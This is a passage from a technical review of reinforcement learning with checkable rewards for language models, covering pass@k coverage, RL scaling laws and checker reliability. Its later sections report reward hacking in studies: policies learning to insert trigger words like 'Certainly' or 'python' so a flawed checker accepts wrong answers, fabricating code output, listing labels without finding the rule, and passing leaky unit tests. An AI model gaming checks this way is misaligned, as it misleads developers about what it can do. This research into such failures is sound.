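| AIME 2025 | 12.0 to 24.0 | 76.7 to 83.3 | 90.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 to 25.8 | 63.1 to 63.7 | 60.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7 to 46.0 | 100.0 to 97.5 | 98.5 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 to 9.9 | 34.0 to 51.0 | 67.0 |

The most common pattern across the experiments, especially in maths, was higher pass@1 with lower pass@1024. But some of the changes in pass@1024 mean very little. GPQA questions are multiple choice, so 1,024 guesses are practically certain to include the right option. Each AIME set has only 30 problems. The drop on AIME 2024 came from two problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. The rise on AIME 2025 also came from two problems. Neither change is statistically significant.

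The BoxNet result is harder to dismiss because the base model was weak on BoxNet and the change is large. Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 12B on the same maths problems, and its BoxNet coverage rose too, from 16% to 30%, although its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 afterwards.

Training can also remove solutions that the base model found fairly often. The base Qwen model solved one CodeContests problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the inputs first. After training on maths and code, it failed every time because all its programs were too slow. Across the benchmark's 377 problems, the trained model failed 22 that the base model had solved and solved 12 that the base model had not.

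Transfer to other subjects was similarly uneven. Maths training raised Qwen's score on the planning benchmark ACPBench from 54.3 to 66.1 but lowered Gemma's from 69.3 to 65.0. On a test of tool use, the same training lowered Qwen's score from 30.9 to 22.7 and raised Gemma's from 43.3 to 52.6.

Some of these changes have little to do with reasoning. When a tool-use question asked for five facts about axolotls, the base Qwen model made a single correct call to the tool. The trained model made the same call, but then went on to write an imaginary exchange and repeated it, which made the answer wrong. In cases like this, training changed when the model stops writing, which looks the same as a lost ability in a test score.

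### Rare strategies and new ones

Cheng and colleagues tested whether training had produced new ways of solving problems. For each of 240 questions, they had a language model sort 16 answers from the base Qwen model and 16 from the maths-trained one by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used a faster binary search.

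That 12.7% is an upper bound on new strategies, and probably a loose one. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that 16 answers won't include it. At 1%, the chance is 85%. A second batch of 16 base answers would also contain some strategies missing from the first, and comparing the two batches would show how much of the 12.7% comes from sampling.

Even if a trained model solves more problems than its base model within 1,024 attempts, training may not have added a new ability. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem on a single attempt from 0.01% to 1%. The chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) then rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. The problem appears newly solved, though the model may only be using an existing strategy 100 times as often. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem could still have a success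 rate of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

In the simplified model Cheng and colleagues also used to explain their scaling curves, this kind of reweighting alone can produce both gains and losses. Training keeps the strategies that the training problems favoured, in their original proportions relative to one another, and drops the rest. Suppose the base model approaches a new problem by enumeration 90% of the time, algebra 9% and binary search 1%, and only binary search works. If the training problems favoured algebra and binary search, the chance of picking the right strategy rises from 1% to 10%. If they favoured enumeration and algebra, it falls to zero. The model is consistent with their results, but it assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't rule out that real training adds new ones.

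### Exploration and new combinations

Several groups have since tried to make training find the solutions it usually misses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss of coverage to problems that the base model solves only rarely, like the hard problem in the opening example. In experiments on 3,000 prompts, ordinary GRPO lost coverage of such problems. Keeping the policy close to the base model on those problems, while training normally on the others, preserved the rare solutions, which supports the idea that much of the loss is avoidable.

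Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Knows Another Way* that when every attempt at a problem fails, the policy has often repeated its most likely strategy. They prompted Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to try other strategies, and gave more attempts to the prompts most likely to produce a mixture of successes and failures. The models improved more than with existing methods, and still gained more from extra attempts at test time. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) inserts steering words at key points in the reasoning, and also reports better scores and more varied reasoning. Both methods make better use of the base model's existing abilities, so they could raise the ceiling of a training recipe without showing that the policy has learned anything fundamentally new.

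The better evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, without showing them $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination and apply it in new settings.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tests this idea with up to 512 attempts per problem. Two models received the same RL training, one that had learned only the separate skills and one that had learned the combined task directly. The first model's lead over its pre-RL version grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of Yue and colleagues' crossover. The second model only became more reliable, and its pre-RL version caught up by 32 attempts. So the same RL data can add an ability or just reinforce one, depending on what the model has already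 learned.

These were controlled tasks, and mathematics may offer fewer chances for training to add abilities. *Primitives and Paths*, by Qin and colleagues, splits mathematical problem solving into planning, execution and verification. Reinforcement learning mostly made execution more reliable on problems the model already knew how to solve. On less familiar problems, the model hit a "coverage wall", meaning it planned too poorly to find solutions.

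*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the combination idea to ordinary problem sets by joining two problems, so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. On chains of three problems, an 8B model trained on these pairs scored 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after ordinary RL, and a 30B model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. But the experiment compares two kinds of RL, so it doesn't show whether the base models could have solved the chains with enough attempts. A base model that gets each link right 20% of the time would complete a chain of three about once in 125 attempts. Pass@1024 would very likely detect that ability in the base model, so training could make success reliable without adding a new ability.

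## Whether larger models and more pretraining raise the ceiling

Tests of coverage hold the base model fixed, but developers might raise the ceiling by spending compute on a larger or longer-trained one. Khatri and colleagues' fitted ceiling rose from 0.61 to 0.71 when they replaced their 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 4 Scout. But Scout differs from the 8B model in architecture as well as size, so this comparison alone can't show what caused the increase.

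### Seven sizes of one model

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, all with the same architecture. They used GRPO on more than 50,000 maths problems, rewarded only correct answers, and tested the models on 500 held-out problems. Over 63 runs, the error rate $L$, the share of held-out problems a model gets wrong, roughly followed

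$$\log L = E(N) - k(N)\log C$$

$C$ is RL compute in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) and $N$ is the model's parameter count. $E(N)$ sets the height of the line for a model of that size, and $k(N)$, the learning efficiency, sets how steeply errors fall. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by $10^{-k}$. With $k = 0.1$, a model that gets 50% of problems wrong would get 40% wrong after a tenfold increase and 32% after another.

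Larger models learn more efficiently, but the advantage grows more slowly at large sizes:

$$k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

$K_{\max}$ is the limit for an infinitely large model, and $N_0$ is the size at which a model reaches half that limit. One fit for the base models gives $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 13.1$ billion parameters. The middle column below follows from these values, and the last column gives the scores Tan and colleagues measured after training.

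| Parameters | Errors removed by ten times the RL compute | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1% | 7.0% |
| 3B | 6% | 18.2% |
| 7B | 10% | 33.8% |
| 14B | 15% | 45.0% |
| 32B | 20% | 54.0% |
| 72B | 23% | 60.7% |
| No limit | 27% | – |

The evidence for saturation depends heavily on the 72B model, the only one above 32B. For the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, $N_0$ is 17.3 or 28.3 billion, depending on which part of the data the fit uses. So efficiency is clearly growing more slowly by 72B, but its limit is uncertain. Given the same small compute budget, the 32B model did better than the 72B model because each of its training steps uses less than half as much compute.

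Taken literally, the formula has no ceiling, because every model's error rate approaches zero as compute grows. But the same fit implies that halving the error rate takes about 430 times the RL compute for the 72B model, 2.5 million times for the 7B model and about $10^{60}$ times for the 0.5B model. Model size would therefore limit the improvement achievable in practice, even without a true ceiling.

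An appendix gives a second formula that does have a ceiling for each size:

$$L = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha} + \frac{\lambda(N)}{1 + (D/D_0(N))^{\beta}}$$

$D$ is the amount of RL data. The last term shrinks to zero as $D$ grows, leaving an error rate that no amount of RL removes. This remaining error is lower for larger models, so their performance ceiling is higher. When Tan and colleagues fitted this formula to the first 30% of each run, it closely matched the rest. The same runs therefore fit both a law with no ceiling and one whose ceiling rises with model size, and they ended too early to show which is right.

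Other properties of the base model matter besides its size. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The first formula fitted again, and they conclude that the scaling is governed by the optimisation process rather than the particular model. But the 70B Llama model peaked at about 50% on the held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the 72B Qwen model, and $K_{\max}$ was 0.089 for the Llama models and 0.128 for the instruction-tuned Qwen models. The 70B and 72B models are nearly the same size and had the same RL, so a gap this large suggests that pretraining has a strong effect.

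They also tested whether reusing problems hurts. With the total amount of training fixed, going through a small set of problems 25 times worked about as well as using fresh problems, but 100 times led to overfitting. Khatri and colleagues' 8B model levelled off after about 18 passes through its problems, so this result is some evidence that repetition didn't cause the levelling off. But Khatri's run was much longer, with nearly a million attempts at problems and 16 answers each time. By comparison, a total of 50,000 problems, counting repeats, contains only 2,000 different ones if each is used 25 times. A model might learn well from repeated problems at first and still eventually have nothing left to learn from them.

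### Pretraining on human chess games

To separate the effect of pretraining from that of size, researchers have to pretrain many models themselves, which is very expensive for ordinary language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* avoids this expense by using chess. The team pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games. It then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was correct. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

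On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the team fitted the pass@1 score $R$ with

$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in human games it hasn't seen. $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference point of $10^{20}$ FLOPs. So $f$ is the score after that much RL, and $g$ is the number of points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. With the team's fitted values, $f$ comes to:

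| Pretraining loss | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.412 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after $10^{20}$ FLOPs of RL | 9% | 14% | 24% | 43% | 68% |

The last column shows the lowest loss that any amount of pretraining could reach, according to a separate fit. Models that predict human moves slightly better thus solve puzzles much better after RL. More RL doesn't erase this advantage. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and score strengthened from 0.93 at $10^{16}$ FLOPs of RL to 0.99 at $10^{20}$.

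Better-pretrained models also improve faster. In the team's main fit, pretraining on ten times as many tokens raises $g$ by about 1.7 points, roughly twice the effect of ten times as many parameters. Size still matters, because a larger model also reaches a lower pretraining loss from the same tokens.

The results so far concern scores at a given amount of RL compute. The direct evidence about ceilings comes from the ten runs of the 20-million-parameter model that continued long enough to level off. Pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation in their fitted ceilings. Since all ten models were the same size, this shows that more pretraining can raise the ceiling without an increase in model size. The team estimates that measuring the ceilings of its larger models would take about ten times as much RL compute per run.

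RL steadily raised pass@1, but it left pass@16 nearly flat for all but the smallest model, and sometimes lowered it slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more. So if coverage limits what RL can achieve, more pretraining is one way to raise that limit.

The chess models also show why RL has difficulty improving coverage. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model preferred.

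### Dividing one budget

The team used its law to find the best way to split a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for the 680-million-parameter model. The larger model becomes the best choice only at larger budgets.

To see what a 28% share means, take a total of $10^{20}$ FLOPs, a round number chosen for the example. Pretraining costs 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token. RL costs 10, of which 2 go on generating the token, 2 on checking its probability under the reference model and 6 on updating the policy. The budget then divides like this:

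| Stage | FLOPs | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $7.1 \times 10^{19}$ | 17.4 billion tokens of human games |
| Supervised fine-tuning | $0.1 \times 10^{19}$ | three passes over 33,000 puzzles |
| RL | $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 4.1 billion tokens in puzzle attempts |

At the best split of compute, one more FLOP brings the same gain in pretraining as in RL. If gains follow the logarithm of compute, the gain from one more FLOP is proportional to the gain per tenfold increase, divided by the compute already spent. Pretraining gets about 2.5 times as much compute as RL at this split, so a tenfold increase in pretraining must improve performance about 2.5 times as much as a tenfold increase in RL. If the best split gave RL a 20% share, the ratio would be about 4.

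RL's share grows because further pretraining brings smaller gains as pretraining loss approaches its floor, while the law assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds as much as the last. The trend also appears in the measured runs, where RL's share rose from 5% to 32% along the best results for the 20-million-parameter model. The exact share doesn't matter much, because scores change very little near the optimum.

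The assumption of constant gains must fail eventually. Suppose a model scores 43% at the reference point and gains a hypothetical 6 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. After ten more tenfold increases, the law predicts a score of 103%. Tan's formula avoids this particular problem because its predicted error rate keeps shrinking but never falls below zero.

The chess law would probably become inaccurate long before it predicted 103%. The 20-million-parameter runs all levelled off below 50%, whereas a straight line through their earlier scores would keep rising. The team treats the straight line as a local approximation to an S-curve and limits its recommendations to the range of compute it observed. Outside that range, if RL gains flattened before pretraining gains did, the best share of compute for RL would stop growing and might fall.

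Predictions for larger models are also less accurate. When the team left out one model size and predicted its results from the others, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model. That model is only 3.4 times the size of the next largest, so these numbers are too unreliable for planning the training of a model a thousand times larger.

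### When a smaller model overtakes a larger one

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, studied how RL scales without language models or pretraining. The Google DeepMind team trained small neural networks to play Starpilot and Craftax, two games in which a program generates new levels. They fitted the best batch size, learning rate and model size, as well as the best agent's performance, against total training compute.

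The best model size grew by a factor of about 2.7 for each tenfold increase in compute, and the rest of the added compute went to more experience of the game. For Craftax, the law fitted to runs of up to $10^{17}$ FLOPs predicted the best size at $10^{18}$ to within 3%. For Starpilot, the prediction was 31% too high, but a model of that size performed almost as well as the best one.

Average game score was hard to predict, so Zheng and colleagues used Elo ratings. They had every pair of agents play the same levels separately and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. A 241-point lead corresponds to winning about 80% of the time.

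Elo has no maximum, so it can keep rising in a straight line even if the game score has a ceiling. The line also showed signs of flattening. At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, agents in both games fell about 80 Elo points short of the prediction. In Craftax, agents of the recommended size gained about 123 points between $10^{18}$ and $10^{19}$, little more than half of what the law implied. The agents at $10^{19}$ still scored 54.0% on Craftax, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%, though they used 135 billion frames of experience and the earlier agent used 4 billion.

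Craftax was also an exception to the rule that more compute favours a larger model. Of two models, the larger did better at $10^{14}$ FLOPs, the smaller at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and the larger again by $10^{15}$. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents swapped one skill for another. The agents first learned to fight enemies, which earns rewards. They stopped fighting when they learned to enter the dungeon on the next level, which earns more and doesn't require fighting on the first level. Replacing a skill instead of adding one didn't require more capacity, so the smaller model benefited from getting more practice for the same compute.

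This depends on how Craftax gives rewards and how the algorithm learns from them, which is why Zheng and colleagues argue against scaling laws for arbitrary environments. A trend that looks smooth over many orders of magnitude can still reverse over part of that range, and another game might have many such reversals. Their conclusion is also a reason not to treat Tan's formula as a general property of RL, because Tan and colleagues tested different model families on a single subject.

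### Does a fixed reward model fall behind?

In experiments on preference training, Hou and colleagues found that larger policies gained less than smaller ones from training against the same learned reward. One explanation is that a stronger policy makes subtler mistakes, so a fixed reward model misses more of them, while a correct checker still catches every one.

To test this, we need to separate it from the fact that a stronger policy has fewer mistakes left to correct. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers, and training at best leaves the policy producing only answers the judge accepts, in their original proportions. With invented numbers:

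| Policy and judge | Errors before | Errors after | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy, judge catches 80% of errors | 50% | 17.4% | 65% |
| Strong policy, judge still catches 80% | 10% | 2.3% | 77% |
| Strong policy, judge now catches 40% | 10% | 6.6% | 34% |
| Strong policy, correct checker | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The weak policy gains 33 points, but the strong policy can gain at most 10 even with a perfect judge, so a smaller gain in points doesn't show that the judge is worse at catching the strong policy's errors. The share of errors removed is a better test because it falls only when the judge misses a larger share of them.

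Before RL, Hou and colleagues' 9B policy averaged 32.3 on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. If its average gain of 4.4% means percentage points, RL removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200B policy gained 1.9, and would have had to start at about 71% to remove the same share of its errors. That seems too high for a 2024 model on tests this hard, so less room for improvement probably doesn't fully explain the larger policy's smaller gain.

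The evidence that the reward model falls behind as the policy grows is mixed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, shows at least that the reward model can be the limiting factor. It compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each used to train the same 7B policy. The largest gave the best scores on the chat benchmark ArenaHard and about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, though code scores differed by less than 1%. With the 7B reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while the 72B model kept answer length much more stable. But the experiment used only one policy size, so it can't show whether a given reward model becomes less adequate as the policy grows.

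Gao and colleagues varied the policy's size and found that the larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, which goes against the explanation. They suggest that a larger policy may be a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from, which would raise its starting score without changing the effect of RL. In Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiments, by contrast, larger policies peaked earlier when trained with reasoning judges.

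If a fixed reward model falls behind the policy it scores, training a larger one on the same labels might not be enough, because those labels may not include examples of a stronger policy's mistakes.

Tan's results, from training with a rule-based check, match what the explanation predicts. In the second formula, $\lambda(N)$ is the largest reduction in error rate that RL could bring to a model of size $N$. For the base models, the fitted values are 7 points at 3B, 19 at 7B, 25 at 14B, 33 at 32B and 31 at 72B. The possible gain therefore grew with size up to 32B and then levelled off, whereas Hou and colleagues' gains were already shrinking over this range of sizes.

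Tan's base models had no instruction tuning, which weakens the comparison. Some of their gain may have come from learning to present answers in the required form, which Hou and colleagues' fine-tuned policies could already do. A fair test, which none of these studies ran, would train policies of several sizes on the same problems, once with a fixed reward model and once with a checker, and compare the shares of errors removed.

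Even with a perfect checker, a fixed set of problems becomes too easy as the policy grows. On the easier chess puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models scored close to the maximum, and their measured gains from further RL were small. Performance can therefore level off as the policy grows under either kind of reward, but with a correct checker the developer can add harder problems without relearning what counts as a good answer.

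### Limits of size and subject

Tan and colleagues tested only dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token, with at most 72 billion parameters and answers of up to 4,096 tokens. They say that they couldn't test how learning efficiency saturates beyond 72B and don't know whether their results hold for mixture-of-experts models. These limits matter for forecasts because a small difference in $K_{\max}$ compounds over many tenfold increases in compute.

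Training on mathematics improved Tan's models on mathematics benchmarks outside their training data, but hardly at all on programming or science questions. On logic puzzles, some larger models, particularly the 14B ones, got worse as training went on. A higher ceiling in one subject is therefore weak evidence of a higher ceiling in others.

The chess team checked its findings on one language model with 1 billion parameters. It saved 14 versions of the model at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, mostly on mathematics, and gave each the same RL on maths problems. As in chess, the versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining tokens improved faster. But the team warns against using its fitted numbers from chess to make predictions for language models, because chess has a vocabulary of 81 tokens, exact rules and little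 need for knowledge of the world.

Khatri and colleagues' runs with an 8B model and Scout are still the best examples of training language models on checkable rewards for long enough to estimate a ceiling well. Establishing even a reliable trend between model size and the ceiling would require similarly long runs at several more sizes, on the same problems and with the same pretraining data.

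## Whether the checker stays reliable under optimisation

Much of the case for training on checkable rewards assumes that the checker is right, but checkers make mistakes. They reject correct answers in an unexpected format, and they accept programs that pass the tests but fail on other inputs. How much these mistakes matter depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

### Random errors

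A checker's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The difference, J = TPR − FPR, is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones.

Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are correct, the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.2. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 9 of the 10 correct ones and 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so two thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong. But J is 0.7, and training still favours correct answers because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, which is 0.27 here. Correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so after division by the standard deviation of 0.444, their average advantages are +1.42 and −0.16. Training therefore makes correct answers more common,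 which lowers the share of rewarded answers that are wrong. That share falls to 18% once half the answers are correct.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a general rule. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in the simplest case

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

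Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and the checker's random errors delay the approach to the ceiling but don't lower it. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, more compute makes the policy worse.

The delay can be long. In the example, $J/\sigma$ is 1.58, compared with 3.33 for a perfect checker, so learning starts at a little under half speed. It falls further behind near the end. With a perfect checker, the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square of training time, but if the checker sometimes rejects correct answers, the error is inversely proportional only to time. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes ten times as long, instead of about three times as long.

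Rad and colleagues tested the rule by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and reversing test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. These are averages over five runs of 1,410 steps:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
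| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The prediction that all runs with positive J reach the same final accuracy is still unconfirmed, because accuracy was still rising when those runs stopped.

The two rows with $J$ at 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The early rate explains this better than the late rates of convergence, the explanation Rad and colleagues give. At 12.8% accuracy, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives. The late rates are better for a checker that never rejects a correct answer, but that checker did worse.

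With a KL penalty, though, even random errors lower the ceiling. Training settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty's pull back towards the starting policy, and a lower J moves that point closer to the start.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors and finds that random errors mostly slow learning. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, and 75.9% when none were. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only a delay.

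J also fails to explain some gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, which have a J of zero, and by 29.1 points with true rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the benchmark, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. Researchers still disagree about how random rewards bring out what a model already knows.

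### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Rad and colleagues reversed results regardless of what an answer contained. But real errors often depend on some property of the answer, and a policy can learn to produce that property.

A checker might accept every correct answer and also any answer containing a certain phrase. If 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase at first, J is 0.99, nearly perfect. But the phrase always earns the reward, so the policy learns to use it. Once every answer contains it, the checker accepts everything, J is zero, and GRPO gets no training signal because all answers receive the same reward. Measuring J before training would have barely revealed this problem.

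Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built checkers like this for sums of decimal numbers. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and used an exact checker to track true accuracy. The results depended on the type of error:

| Checker's error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay, while the policy abandons the format |
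| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse to near zero |

In the third case, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% with the keyword "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The keywords had different effects because the model added "Certainly" to reasoning that was mostly sound, but with "python" it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output.

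The collapse is a serious problem for the J rule. That checker accepted every correct answer, so J could never fall below zero and, according to the rule, accuracy shouldn't have fallen. The rule assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded. If some are much more likely to be rewarded than others, training can shift the policy towards them.

The overall error rate does not predict the damage either. A checker that accepted wrong answers on one side of the true value could cause a collapse, whereas one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, despite its higher error rate. Presumably the one-sided checker drew the policy's answers away from the true value, while the two-sided one left them centred there.

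The keywords were artificial, but something similar happens with ordinary rule-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi include an experiment by Helff and colleagues in which the model had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the labels were right. The model learned to list labels without finding the rule. From about step 250, the checker's score kept rising while the score on a stricter measure stopped improving. This is overoptimisation, even though the reward was not learned. When the checker also tested answers on equivalent versions of the problem, the two scores did not diverge, so the fault lay in what the first checker tested.

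### How often tests and answer keys are wrong

Gupta and Joshi find that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it. Programs that compare maths answers with a known solution mostly err by rejecting correct ones. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in maths and 42% to 65% in general science. A language model judging answers on MATH-500 was more prone to the opposite error, accepting 33.6% of wrong answers and rejecting 16.2% of correct ones.

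Unit tests also tend to accept incorrect code, because a few tests can't cover every input. In Rajan's audit of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a single attempt produced a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks, and repeated attempts did so on 28.5%. These figures count tasks where a determined search finds a gap in the tests, so the share of ordinary wrong patches that pass could be much lower.

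Repairing tests that accept wrong solutions can produce tests that reject correct ones. When language models wrote replacement tests, 61.9% wrongly rejected the reference solution. A developer who measures only false positives could mistake such a repair for an improvement.

Even formal proofs leave room for error. The Lean proof checker certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must first translate the original problem into that statement correctly. One audit of five proof benchmarks reported 4,833 faults, including statements that had no real content or could not be proved. Only 398 of these faults were proved mechanically, so the rest are less certain.

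Most of these rates come from fixed sets of answers, but training changes the answers the policy gives. In one study outside RL, a checker without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If that also happens during training, J could fall as more compute makes the policy stronger. Gupta and Joshi treat this as a hypothesis for checkers with reference answers.

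### Training on leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of real gaps in unit tests. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and a later project, MBPP+, added about 105 more for each. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 of the tasks, one rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with all other settings the same. Zhang registered the main comparison and the criterion for judging it before collecting the data.

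The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the stricter ones. On 292 held-out tasks scored with the extra tests, the model trained on the stricter tests was only 0.20 points ahead. The upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. So the leaky tests inflated the reward without measurably reducing the model's ability.

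A margin of 1.5 points is generous, though, because training raised held-out scores by less than 3 points in either version. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. About 48% were wrong, and most of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests or other problems unrelated to the model. In about 12% of the groups with any accepted answer, every accepted answer failed the extra tests, so GRPO reinforced only those programs. Yet the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, which suggests that training on the leaky tests rewarded mistakes the models already made, without introducing new ones.

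Two other model families gave broadly similar results, and neither showed any growth in exploitation over runs of 800 steps. This is fairly good evidence for DeepSeek's coding model but weaker evidence for Llama 3.2 1B, where the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so a stronger model might still learn to exploit gaps in the checker that these models could not.

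### Mistakes that many problems accept

Zhang's errors were also systematic, since a wrong program that passes a fixed set of tests will pass every time. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest that such errors spread in some experiments and not in others because the experiments differ in how many problems accept the same mistake.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give a certain wrong answer on every problem. A share $u$ of the problems accept that answer, and the policy's overall pass rate is $V$. Before any division by the standard deviation, the answer has an advantage of $1-V$ where the checker accepts it and $-V$ where the checker rejects it. On average that is

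$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

All the problems train the same parameters, so the answer tends to become more common if $u$ is above $V$ and rarer if it is below. A mistake that passes on 30% of problems becomes more common while the pass rate is under 30%, then starts to become rarer. A keyword that passes on every problem has a $u$ of 1, so training always reinforces it. A careless habit that passes on a few programming tasks and fails on the rest has a low $u$, which may be why Zhang saw no growth. In a real model, $u$ also has to be weighted by which problems the policy makes the mistake on and how much training on one problem affects the others through the shared parameters.

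Li and colleagues tested this on a network with about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted one wrong answer to each problem, so its error rate stayed the same while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but raised it to an average of 16.0% when all 64 shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

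The runs behind the 16.0% average varied widely, and the median run ended slightly below 12.8%. At the next higher learning rate, though, wrong answers increased in all ten runs. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a tiny model, but Li and colleagues present the mechanism as only a hypothesis about the larger studies.

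It also affects which errors a developer should fix first. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

### Correcting the reward and checking the checker

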